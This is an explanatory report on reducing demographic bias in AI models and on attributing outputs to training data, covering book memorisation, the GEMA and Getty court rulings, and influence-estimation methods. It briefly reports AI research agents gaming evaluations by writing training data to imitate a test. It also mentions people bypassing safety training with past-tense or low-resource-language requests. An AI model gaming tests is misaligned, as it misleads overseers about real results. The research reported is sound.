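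A product therefore has to infer what each request implies, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million requests for people are historically specific, and that the software recognises 95 per cent of these. It would add inappropriate variety to the other 1,000. If it also misclassified 5 per cent of the remaining requests as historical, 49,000 requests would get the model's defaults, without the added variety. Lowering the threshold for classifying a request as historical would reduce the first kind of error but increase the second.

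### Filtering and selecting the outputs

As a last step, developers can filter the model's output. A filter can block an answer that contains a racial insult, but it cannot detect that an image generator draws too few women as chief executives, because it checks one picture at a time and each picture of a man is acceptable on its own.

Blocking offensive outputs can also remove a legitimate function, as happened with Google Photos. The software labels users' pictures and does not generate new ones, but the remedy is the same. It had labelled Black people as apes, and after years of failed repairs, Google turned off the recognition of primates altogether, Biderman and colleagues write. This stopped the offensive labels, but the product still could not recognise gorillas more than a decade after the original complaints.

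Software can also generate extra pictures and select a balanced set from them. If a model draws women in 10 per cent of its portraits, getting 50 women and 50 men means generating about 500 pictures and discarding 400. For Stable Diffusion's pictures of lawyers, 98.7 per cent of which showed men at the highest number of steps, it would take around 3,850. The selection also depends on another program's estimate of each person's gender.

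Changing how the model samples is much cheaper than most other remedies, which require more training. Roos and colleagues therefore suggest combining sampler settings with those remedies. Developers use strong guidance because it usually gives better pictures that fit the prompt more closely, though with less variety. Turning it down to reduce a skew gives up some of that quality.

### The dispute over fixing models after training

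All these remedies, except changes to the original data, correct a model after it has learned the bias. Biderman and colleagues compare this to film crews who put off fixing problems during shooting and "fix it in post". They argue that developers keep asking how to remove an unwanted behaviour but seldom why the model developed it.

The argument for late correction is that it works quickly on the behaviour it targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned teams of five AI agents to ten faults, including social bias, meaning that a person's demographic group influences what the model writes. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and used the score to plan the next attempt. Each attempt took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, a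 processor for AI work, and each search lasted at most 48 hours. At about $4 an hour per agent, model fees were less than $1,000 for each fault, excluding the cost of the processors.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 on a test has closed half the gap to a perfect score, a share of 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests of the same fault. Shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 give 0.42, but a share of zero on any test makes the mean zero, so a method could not succeed by improving results on only one test.

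For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all simulated conversations designed to provoke the fault. The researchers excluded 2.4 per cent of the agents' runs for cheating, which included writing training data to imitate a test.

The side effects are less certain. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it lowered the model's score on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions by more than the new score's margin of error, so a small loss could pass. None of these tests would reveal that a model had stopped recognising legitimate differences between groups, as some models did when Wang and colleagues told them to be unbiased.

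Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, but object that they are brittle and teach developers little. They cite research in which people got around safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and research in which further training on harmless examples weakened the safety training. They also cite evidence that bias from pretraining survives later training. They think developers should be able to see a bias forming during training and change the mix of data before the bias becomes entrenched.

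They also anticipated the kind of automation that Chen and colleagues use, and warned that it could improve scores without improving understanding. Chen and colleagues partly address this by requiring each agent to write a short paper on its method before seeing any results. A person can then follow what the agent did and why it expected the method to work, but the paper does not explain how the model acquired the bias.

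The two positions differ most over what a firm should do now. Biderman and colleagues admit that no training method yet produces a chosen level of bias, so a developer with a biased model on the market cannot simply adopt their alternative. Some work on late correction is moving to earlier stages. After the damage to Llama, Zhang and colleagues recommended mixing corrective examples into the general post-training data instead of adding them to a finished model. Research on the causes has also started. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. The framework covers traits in general, and nobody has yet used it to prevent a demographic bias.

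### Whether a fix carries over

A fix is of limited use if it works only on requests like those in the training examples. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The statement is useful evidence because it comes from inside a leading developer and concerns its own models. However, it summarises experience with many kinds of behaviour and gives no rate for social bias.

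Chen and colleagues' fixes carried over to unseen tests, longer conversations and larger models, which counts against a general rule that fixes stay narrow. But when the agents worked against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Using varied tests in training seems to matter a great deal, and a developer has to know the fault well enough to assemble them. The unseen tests also measured the same fault as the training tests, so success on them does not mean that a model trained to write fair stories will also rank job applicants fairly.

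In the 2025 study that edited internal representations, written instructions against discrimination worked in simple tests but failed when hiring prompts included realistic details, such as a company's culture and a limit on the number of interviews. Putting good examples in a prompt can also be less effective than training a model on them. When Zhang and colleagues put 20 anti-sycophancy examples in the prompt, the model still failed on 35 per cent of unfamiliar kinds of request, compared with 5.3 per cent after training.

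Bias is harder to reduce across languages. A developer who corrects a political slant in English has to test each topic again in every other language, given the differences that Amayuelas and colleagues found.

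## What it means to attribute an output, and when a model copies

Attribution, the other problem, means linking an output to the sources behind it, but people use the word in different ways. Creative Commons defines attribution as giving appropriate credit to the people and sources behind a work. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean acknowledging that a model in some way used a work to produce an output. Many users would also call it attribution when a chatbot adds a link to a finished answer, even if the linked page played no part in the answer.

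The word "attribution" covers at least five questions, and one output can get a different answer to each. In one invented example, a chatbot writes that the Alder Bridge closed in 1987 after an inspector found cracks in its cables. The training data has 1,000 web pages with this fact, one by the local journalist who uncovered it and 999 that repeat it in their own words. In a second invented example, the magazine editor who wanted a picture of a fox on a frozen lake asks for it in the style of a named living painter. The training data includes 300 of the painter's pictures, with her name in the captions.

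| Question | The bridge sentence | The fox picture |
|---|---|---|
| Copying: does the output reproduce a particular source? | No, the wording matches none of the pages | No, none of her pictures shows this scene |
| Influence: would the output have been different if the developer had left the source out of the training data? | Hardly, for any one page; yes, for all 1,000 together | Hardly, for most single pictures; probably, for all 300 |
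| Resemblance: is the output like the source? | Yes, for most of the pages | Yes, for her work and for her imitators' work |
| Support: does the source show that the output is true? | The inspector's report does, even if the model never learned from it | The picture makes no factual claim |
| Credit: whom should the user or the company acknowledge or pay? | Arguably the journalist | People disagree |

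A program that looked for the page most similar to the bridge sentence might return a travel blog. The blog did not uncover the fact, is weaker evidence for it than the inspector's report, and made almost no difference to what the model wrote. Wührl and colleagues say that common facts such as "grass is green" need no attribution and newsworthy claims do, with a large grey area between them. The bridge's closure was news in 1987 but has since become common knowledge, so it is debatable whether the journalist still deserves credit.

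In the fox example, the editor named the painter, so it is clear whose style the picture was meant to imitate. But the model also needed other people's pictures to learn what a fox looks like. Copyright generally protects particular works, not styles, so the painter may have a moral claim to credit without a legal one.

A developer can also credit whole datasets or list the web addresses it collected. Creative Commons points out that a list of millions of links is of little use to most readers. Such a list also does not show which pages affected a given answer.

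Whether AI made a work at all is a separate question. Readers could learn from a label that software generated the fox picture and still know nothing about the painter, or see her name in the credits and not realize that she never touched the picture.

### How to tell whether a model has stored a passage

Researchers can test copying more directly than the other four. A model has memorised a training example if it stores the example closely enough to reproduce it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from extraction, which means getting the example to appear in an output. If a model without web access outputs a long and distinctive passage from its training data, it must have stored the passage. A failed attempt to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't stored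 it, since a different input might have worked.

A stored passage is not a file inside the model. It consists of parameters that make each token of the passage very probable once the previous ones are in place. To measure this, Cooper and colleagues take 100 consecutive tokens from a book and give the model the first 50. They then calculate the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

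p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability the model gives the first of those tokens, p₂ is the probability it gives the second once the first is in place, and so on. The researchers can read these probabilities off the model without generating any text. The result depends on the sampling settings. The researchers used a temperature of 1 and allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Generating the passage once takes 1/p attempts on average.

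| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Attempts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.000000000004% | 24 trillion |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 99% | 60.5% | 1.7 |

The 54 per cent in the top row is the share of "she" after "the nurse said" in the earlier example. If each token were only that likely, a model would almost never match a 50-token passage by luck. One version of Meta's Llama 1 had a 35.2 per cent chance of reproducing a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, so it would need about three attempts on average.

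Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 per cent. To check that passages do not meet this threshold by chance, they tested Llama models on books published after the models' training ended. In one 2025 novel, excluding its copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold.

### Why repetition matters

Every time a passage occurs in the training data, the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the passage's tokens slightly more probable. If the passage occurs once, later adjustments for other documents can easily undo the effect. If it occurs on thousands of pages, the program adjusts the parameters in the same direction thousands of times. The probability of a 50-token passage is the product of its 50 token probabilities, so these increases compound. If each token's probability rises from 70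 to 90 per cent, the whole passage becomes about 290,000 times more probable.

Cooper and colleagues saw the effect of repetition in Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. They tested it on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4 could not reproduce any text unique to the book, but it could reproduce passages in four places where the book quotes something famous, including the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Those quotations appear all over the internet, so anyone who compared the output only with Coates's book would have named the wrong source.

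Repetition only partly explains why models memorise some data and not other data, and Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons are not fully understood. Larger models also tend to memorise more.

The same formula suggests why the Apertus team left 2 per cent of tokens out of the training penalty. If the program omits the same tokens each time a passage recurs, about 64 per cent of 50-token passages will contain at least one token that the model was never trained to predict at that point. A single gap can be enough to stop the model from reproducing the passage. If the model gives that token a probability of 5 per cent instead of 95, the probability of the whole passage is 19 times lower.

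### How much of a book a model can contain

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and other developers used for training. The team moved its 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. It then calculated each book's coverage, the share of its text in at least one passage the model would reproduce with a given probability.

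| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
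| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B learned from both George Orwell's *1984* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta over the use of their books. It memorised practically all of *1984* but very little of *Sandman Slim*. Averages hide such differences, and the model could reproduce only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from Books3. A company may therefore be right that memorisation is rare even when a novelist is right that the model contains her book.

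High coverage means that a model can reproduce a book in short pieces when given the genuine text that comes before each one. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model can write out the whole book in one go, but the team did get Llama 3.1 70B to produce a near-perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book that way.

For most of the 200 books, Llama 3.1 70B had coverage below 2 per cent even at the 0.1 per cent threshold, although it exceeded 10 per cent for many others. These counts do not represent Books3 as a whole, because the team drew only half of the sample at random and chose the rest by hand, including many popular titles it expected models to have memorised.

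The method probably underestimates memorisation, because it doesn't count a passage if even one word differs. Giving the model up to 800 tokens of preceding text extracted more of the books, though the gains levelled off and parts of some books never appeared. The same researchers later found that a model often reproduces passages near the 0.1 per cent threshold almost word for word on the first attempt when it is set to always choose the most probable token. The figure of 1,000 attempts in the earlier table therefore applies only to exact copies under random sampling.

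These percentages describe Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, and not current models. Commercial models are harder to measure, because their developers keep the weights private and seldom reveal the probability of every token in a given text. But researchers have extracted training data from commercial products too, and a German court has found copied lyrics in ChatGPT's output.

### Two rulings on whether a model contains copies

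A memorised passage may or may not be a "copy" in the legal sense. This matters because US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include a model, as Cooper and colleagues point out. Courts in London and Munich reached apparently opposite conclusions on the question within a week of each other in November 2025. Both cases were about the model itself, a separate issue from whether a developer may use works for training.

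The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA, a collecting society that manages rights for songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies. LG München I, a regional court (Landgericht), ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025).

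Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics. The chatbot output them without searching the web. The texts were clearly recognisable but not identical to the originals, so a test for exact matches alone could have missed some of the copying. The court found the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance, and it rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had provoked the outputs.

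Under EU and German law, a reproduction is any physical fixation of a work that people can perceive, directly or with a device. OpenAI argued that its parameters reflect patterns learned from the whole training set, and that a copy would have to be a distinct set of data somewhere in the model. The court held that neither point mattered as long as the lyrics could be retrieved. It compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards much of a recording but is still a copy, and to a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's data throughout the file.

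OpenAI also relied on an exception that allows firms to copy works to analyse them for patterns. The court accepted that this exception covers copies a developer makes while assembling training data. It did not extend the exception to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because storing a whole text goes beyond analysing it.

The comparison with an MP3 file is imperfect because the file plays the same song every time, while a model reproduces a passage only with some probability. LG München I considered this difference irrelevant and added that a copy is still a copy even if it is difficult to retrieve. By that reasoning, a passage that takes thousands of attempts to extract could infringe copyright. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the law may need a more practical threshold, since the real-world risk from such a passage may be small.

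In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs without permission. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty dropped its two most direct copyright claims before the trial ended. It had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said had produced infringing pictures.

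The remaining copyright claim was about importing and distributing the model. UK law prohibits dealing in an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because developing it had involved copying photographs, but did not argue that the model stored any of them.

The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an article need not be a physical object, but she dismissed the claim. In an earlier case about a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second, a court had decided that the chip was an infringing copy only while it contained the data. Stable Diffusion's parameters had never contained a copy of a photograph, so the model could not be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*).

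Getty did succeed in part on its trade mark claims, because Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks in its pictures. Every picture on Getty's websites displays a watermark, so the watermark probably appeared in the training data far more often than any single photograph. A watermark in an output is a visible trace of the training data, but it identifies only the agency, not a particular picture.

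The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The Munich court considered nine recognisable lyrics. The London judge had no remaining claim about copied outputs to decide, and the claimant did not say that the model stored its works. A single model can contain most of one book and almost none of another, so a court cannot infer from one set of works whether the model contains copies of others.

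Neither ruling has settled the law. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the German case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the regional court also ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), that case involved six compositions, the court again treated memorisation in the model as an infringement, and the decision directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The legal reasoning is hard to reconcile, but the evidence was again different.

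In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short High Court ruling of 16 December, Smith allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". She said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on that question. Getty was due to make its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an infringing copy need not involve an actual copy. If Getty wins on that ground, Stability could be liable even though nobody has shown that Stable Diffusion contains any photographs.

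A ruling by the EU's highest court may affect the German cases. In a non-binding opinion, an adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for responses from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*.

### Why copying is the easiest case, and a small one

Copying is the easiest case for attribution because a tester, such as a songwriter checking for her own lyrics, needs only the output and the suspected source. If both contain the same long, distinctive passage, the tester can establish the link without knowing how the model works or retraining it.

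Finding the source of an output is harder when nobody suspects a particular one, because it requires searching the training data, which most companies do not publish. Without the data, researchers can still examine how certain the model was about each token. The Munich judgment describes unusually high certainty as a sign of memorisation. Such certainty can show that a passage probably came from the training data, but not who wrote it.

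Even a perfect match identifies a work more reliably than it identifies the document the model learned it from. The lyrics of a famous song are probably on many websites, and any of them is enough to identify the songwriter. But if one site's owner had opted out of crawling and another had not, the lyrics alone cannot show whether the developer respected the opt-out, because they are the same on both sites.

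Most outputs contain no copied text that could be matched to a source. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 0.6 per cent of Books3 passages, but this was in a test designed to find copies, which gave the model 50 tokens from the book each time. Users seldom begin a request that way. The share of copied text in a real product depends on what people ask for, and would be higher in a service used to look up lyrics than in one used to draft emails.

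Much of what people ask for resembles the bridge sentence or the fox, where the chatbot rewords a widely known fact or the image service draws a new scene in a familiar style. Wührl and colleagues note that matching strings of text can trace some facts to a source, but not the style of a piece of creative writing. Similarly, a search for copies would find none of the painter's 300 pictures in the fox, even if the model learned the style entirely from them. To show that it did, she would need evidence of what the model would have drawn without her work.

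## How the influence of training examples is estimated

The direct way to get that evidence is to train a second model on the same data without the painter's 300 pictures, then give both models the same request and the same starting static. If the two foxes differ clearly, her work influenced the result. This leave-one-out test defines attribution in the sense of influence. It can leave out one picture, one document or an artist's whole work.

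Researchers usually express the change in the output through a single number, f, which they can calculate from the model. For text, f is often the penalty −log *p* that the model would get for the output in question. The influence of a unit z is then

f(model trained without z) − f(model trained on everything)

A developer could answer the painter's question with one extra training run, but would need an extra run for each document to get a figure for all of them. For Apertus, that would mean 15 billion extra runs if its training documents averaged 1,000 tokens. Comparing a single pair of runs can also mislead, because models that start from different random parameters end up different even when trained on identical data. To measure the effect of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, *LoRIF* (2026) averaged over 50 random starting points. Each starting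 point required one model trained on all the data and one more for each example, trained without it, for a total of 2,550 training runs.

### A shortcut from statistics

Influence functions estimate the same quantity without retraining. According to *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), they originated in 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017.

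Training looks for the parameters at which the average penalty over all n examples is lowest. Each example pulls the parameters towards values that would suit it, and at the lowest point the pulls cancel out. Without example z they no longer cancel, so the lowest point moves. The formula uses the slope and curvature at the old point to estimate how far it moves and what that does to f:

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

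- ∇L(z), the gradient of the penalty on z, lists how fast that penalty would rise as each parameter increased.
- H, the Hessian, is a table describing the curvature of the average penalty. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, turns the missing pull into a movement of the parameters, which is larger in directions where the curvature is low.
- ∇f lists how fast f would rise as each parameter increased.

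A simple test of the formula uses a model with one parameter, θ, trained on the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10. If the penalty for each number z is ½(θ − z)², the average penalty is lowest when θ is the mean, 5. The gradient for z is θ − z, and the curvature is 1. Since f is θ itself, ∇f is also 1. For z = 10, the formula gives ¼ × 1 × 1 × (5 − 10) = −1.25.

| Number removed | New mean | True change | Shortcut |
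|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.00 | +1.00 | +0.75 |
| One of the 4s | 5.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 3.33 | −1.67 | −1.25 |

The shortcut ranks the numbers correctly but underestimates every effect by a quarter, because it uses the curvature for all four numbers. Without one of them, the curvature is three quarters as large, and dividing the estimate of −1.25 by 0.75 gives the exact effect, −1.67. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be only 0.1 per cent.

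Neural networks violate the assumptions behind this method. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that developers rarely train a model until the average penalty stops falling, so the parameters usually don't minimize it. The curvature is zero or negative in some directions, so H may have no inverse. Standard fixes make the calculation possible but shift its result away from the leave-one-out effect.

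### Comparing compressed gradients

The formula is also too large to calculate. For the smaller Apertus model, H would have 8 billion rows and 8 billion columns. The K-FAC and EK-FAC methods treat each layer of the model separately and build that layer's part of H from much smaller tables.

The simplest methods ignore curvature and only compare gradients, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose the gradient is (2, −1) for an output, (3, 0) for one training example and (1, 2) for another. The first example scores 6 and the second scores 0. A small training step on the first would also lower the penalty on the output, while a step on the second would barely change it.

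Each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. At two bytes an entry, one gradient from the smaller Apertus model takes up 16 gigabytes. TRAK and TrackStar therefore replace the entries with far fewer random combinations of them, which roughly preserve the scores. With 10,000 combinations, a gradient takes up 20 kilobytes. A developer can calculate the compressed gradients for the training data once, store them, and compare each new output's gradient with them.

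### Following the actual run

Other methods trace the training run that produced the model. MAGIC starts from the penalty on an output and works backwards through every update, calculating how a small change to the parameters at each one would have affected that penalty. Combining this with the gradients of the examples in an update gives the effect of leaving one of them out. SOURCE approximates the calculation by dividing the run into segments. AdamW-influence accounts for AdamW, a widely used rule for turning gradients into updates.

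Small changes can grow as they pass through thousands of updates. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters learning arithmetic. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent a step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵² over 30,518 steps. Common number formats can only hold values up to about 10³⁸, and 44.7 per cent of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth gave the team usable numbers, but these barely predicted what happened when the team removed data and retrained the model.

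MAGIC's predictions were accurate over windows of 100 training steps in a model with 152 million parameters, scoring 0.86 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. It could therefore estimate how text from a short stretch of training affected the model, but not how text from the whole run did. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) likewise identifies the length of the training path and the size of the updates as main sources of error in methods of this kind.

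Following the training run also changes what is being estimated. Biderman and colleagues explain that some methods estimate an example's influence as if the data were reshuffled and the model trained again, while others estimate its influence on the model produced by the actual run. The results differ because examples that come late in training have more influence on the finished model. Suppose the training data contains two equally informative pages about the Alder Bridge, one placed near the start by the shuffle and the other near the end. Their influence is the same when averaged over many shuffles, but the later page may have much more in the actual run.

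Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in training runs that differed in random start, batch size or update rule. A block's rank in one run barely predicted its rank in another, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Even so, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among the most influential blocks, both helpful and harmful, in every run.

An example's influence can be estimated for the actual training run or as an average over possible runs, and which estimate matters depends on the purpose. A developer investigating why a model makes a certain mistake needs the estimate for the actual run, while one deciding which data to buy for the next model needs the average. Anyone dividing royalties by influence would have to choose between the two, and using the actual run would make an author's share depend partly on the random order of the training data.

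### Training on the output to find its sources

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) test how training a model on an output changes its loss on each training example, rather than how each example affects the output.

In one method, researchers make two copies of the finished model. They train one copy for ten steps to make the output more probable and the other for ten steps to make it less probable, while limiting how much they change the parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. Then they run every training example through both copies and score it by the difference between its two penalties. An example with penalties of 2.1 and 2.6 scores 0.5, and one with penalties of 3.00 and 3.01 scores 0.01. The method assumes that the examples most affected by the output are also the ones that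 most affected it. Because the score ignores the sign of the difference, it does not show whether an example made the output more or less likely.

In one test, a small model trained on Wikipedia abstracts wrote that ancient Rome was a civilisation "centered on the city of Rome". The highest-scoring training example was an article containing that phrase. The team also tried the method on a model trained on old books, where influence could lie in style. For four passages the model had written, the team removed the 20, 50 or 100 highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. This raised the penalty on the passages more than removing the examples chosen by TrackStar, keyword search or a text-similarity model. The test checks the method directly against retraining, but the sample is small.

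The obstacle is the amount of computation, since every new output requires two passes over the whole training set. By a common rule of thumb, running a model on a token takes a third of the computation needed to train on it, so tracing one Apertus output this way would take about two thirds as much computation as pretraining did.

### Who can run these methods

| Method | Model access | Data access | Other requirements |
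|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | None to the original weights | Full training data | Training code and a new run for each unit |
| Influence functions, compressed gradients | Weights | Full training data | Gradients for every example |
| Following the run | Weights and other values saved during training, or a replay | Full training data in its original order | Settings of the update rule |
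| Training on the output | Weights | Full training data | Two passes over the data for each output |
| Matching patches of pictures | None | Full training data | Comparison with every training picture |

A customer of a closed model cannot calculate gradients from its outputs alone and has no training data to score. If a developer releases the weights but keeps the data secret, outsiders can calculate gradients but still lack the data to score. Outsiders could run these methods on Apertus if they could pay for the computing.

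*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in the last row of the table, which is designed for image models whose weights are secret. It compares small patches of a generated picture with patches of every training picture, at two resolutions, and adds up the similarities. In the paper's tests, it performed almost as well as methods that use gradients. But the painter would still need the company's training pictures to use it. The score depends only on the pictures, so if two different models trained on the same collection drew the same fox, the method would give both the same sources.

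### How well the estimates match retraining

A common check is the linear datamodeling score. The tester trains models on random subsets of the data and, for each subset, adds up the influence scores of the examples in it. The totals predict which models will do best on a given output, and the score is the rank correlation between that prediction and the actual results:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

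Here m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and actual rank. If the predicted order of four models is A, B, C, D and the actual order is A, C, B, D, then ρ is 0.8. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and guessing would score 0 on average.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of correlation in *dattri-LLM* to compare methods on three language models. They trained each pretrained model on 512 more passages of 128 tokens. They then removed 50 of the passages one at a time, replayed the training each time, and measured how the penalty changed on 64 other passages. The table gives the correlation between the estimates and the measured changes, followed by the time needed to score all 64 passages on one GPU.

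| Method | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, full gradients | 0.85 (19 min) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, sampled gradients | 0.76 (28 s) | 0.64 (1.7 min) | 0.63 (2.8 min) |
| MAGIC | 0.83 (21 min) | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.77 (14 min) | 0.28 (7.8 h) | Out of disk space |
| EK-FAC | 0.66 (17 s) | 0.43 (7.5 min) | 0.40 (57 min) |
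| TrackStar | 0.52 (34 s) | 0.33 (4.8 min) | 0.37 (6.1 min) |

The estimates are clearly informative, even for the 7-billion-parameter model. But training in the test lasted only 16 updates, and Apertus trained on more than 200 million times as many tokens. The test measures the influence of a little extra text on a model that had already done nearly all its learning. It also replays the actual run, which favours methods designed to follow that run.

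Liu and colleagues' software can process much larger models. On four GPUs, simple gradient comparison handled 8.6 passages of 512 tokens a second with a 72-billion-parameter model, about the size of the larger Apertus. At that speed, one pass over Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would take four GPUs roughly 108 years, or 4,000 GPUs about 39 days. The developer could reuse the stored gradients for later outputs. The speed test shows that a rich developer could do the calculation, but not that the results would be accurate.

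Acting on the scores may also lead to errors. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing data or changing its weight.

### Tests with known sources

Another way to check a method is to plant a fact in the training data and see whether the method finds it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned each fact only from the documents stating it.

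When only one document stated each fact, the influence-estimation method TRAK ranked that document first about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents stated the fact in different words, they made up fewer than 10 per cent of TRAK's top 50 results. The score of EK-FAC, another estimation method, fell less, from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25, a standard keyword search that does not use the model, did well throughout because the invented functions in the test had unusual names.

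The team traced much of the failure to how the methods treat individual tokens. The evidence for a fact may occupy only a few tokens of a document, and averaging over all the others dilutes it. The usual loss function makes this worse because its gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. A token the model predicts with 99 per cent confidence therefore contributes very little, even though it may be the one that states the fact.

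Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using −log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) to calculate the gradients, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a benchmark by other researchers, removing the documents TRAK chose with the new gradients and retraining the model reduced its accuracy by 40 per cent, compared with 8 per cent with the original gradients. However, the best number of tokens varies by task, and a developer tracing a real output can't tune it because the correct documents aren't known. The team advises caution in using current methods for copyright or credit.

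Facts in ordinary text are harder to test, because a model can pick them up in several ways. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on all the data and one without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that mention only one half. For facts that only the first model learned, they checked the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores. At most 35 per cent mentioned both halves. For models trained on Wikipedia, the best result was 26 per cent.

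Two thirds of the top ten sentences in one Wikipedia test mentioned only one half of the fact. These were not all mistakes, because a model may well learn from them that "Paris" is a likely answer to questions about capitals. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which probably ranked high because the method gives extra weight to single words in very short texts. A sentence can therefore influence an answer without supporting it, so someone who used influence scores to find evidence for a claim would often get the wrong documents.

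### Where the methods disagree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on 35 models in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. Some methods used gradients, some the model's internal representations, some a separate text-similarity model and some overlapping words. For pairs of training documents, they tested how often one method's scores predicted which document another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time, and predictions between different types of method were right less than 65 per cent of the time, except between word overlap and text similarity.

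Low agreement does not show which method is wrong, and Schoenegger and Roth did not test that. They acknowledge that it makes abuse possible, because someone could try several methods and report the one that supports their claim. A company that wanted to play down an author's contribution could do this as easily as the author's lawyer could.

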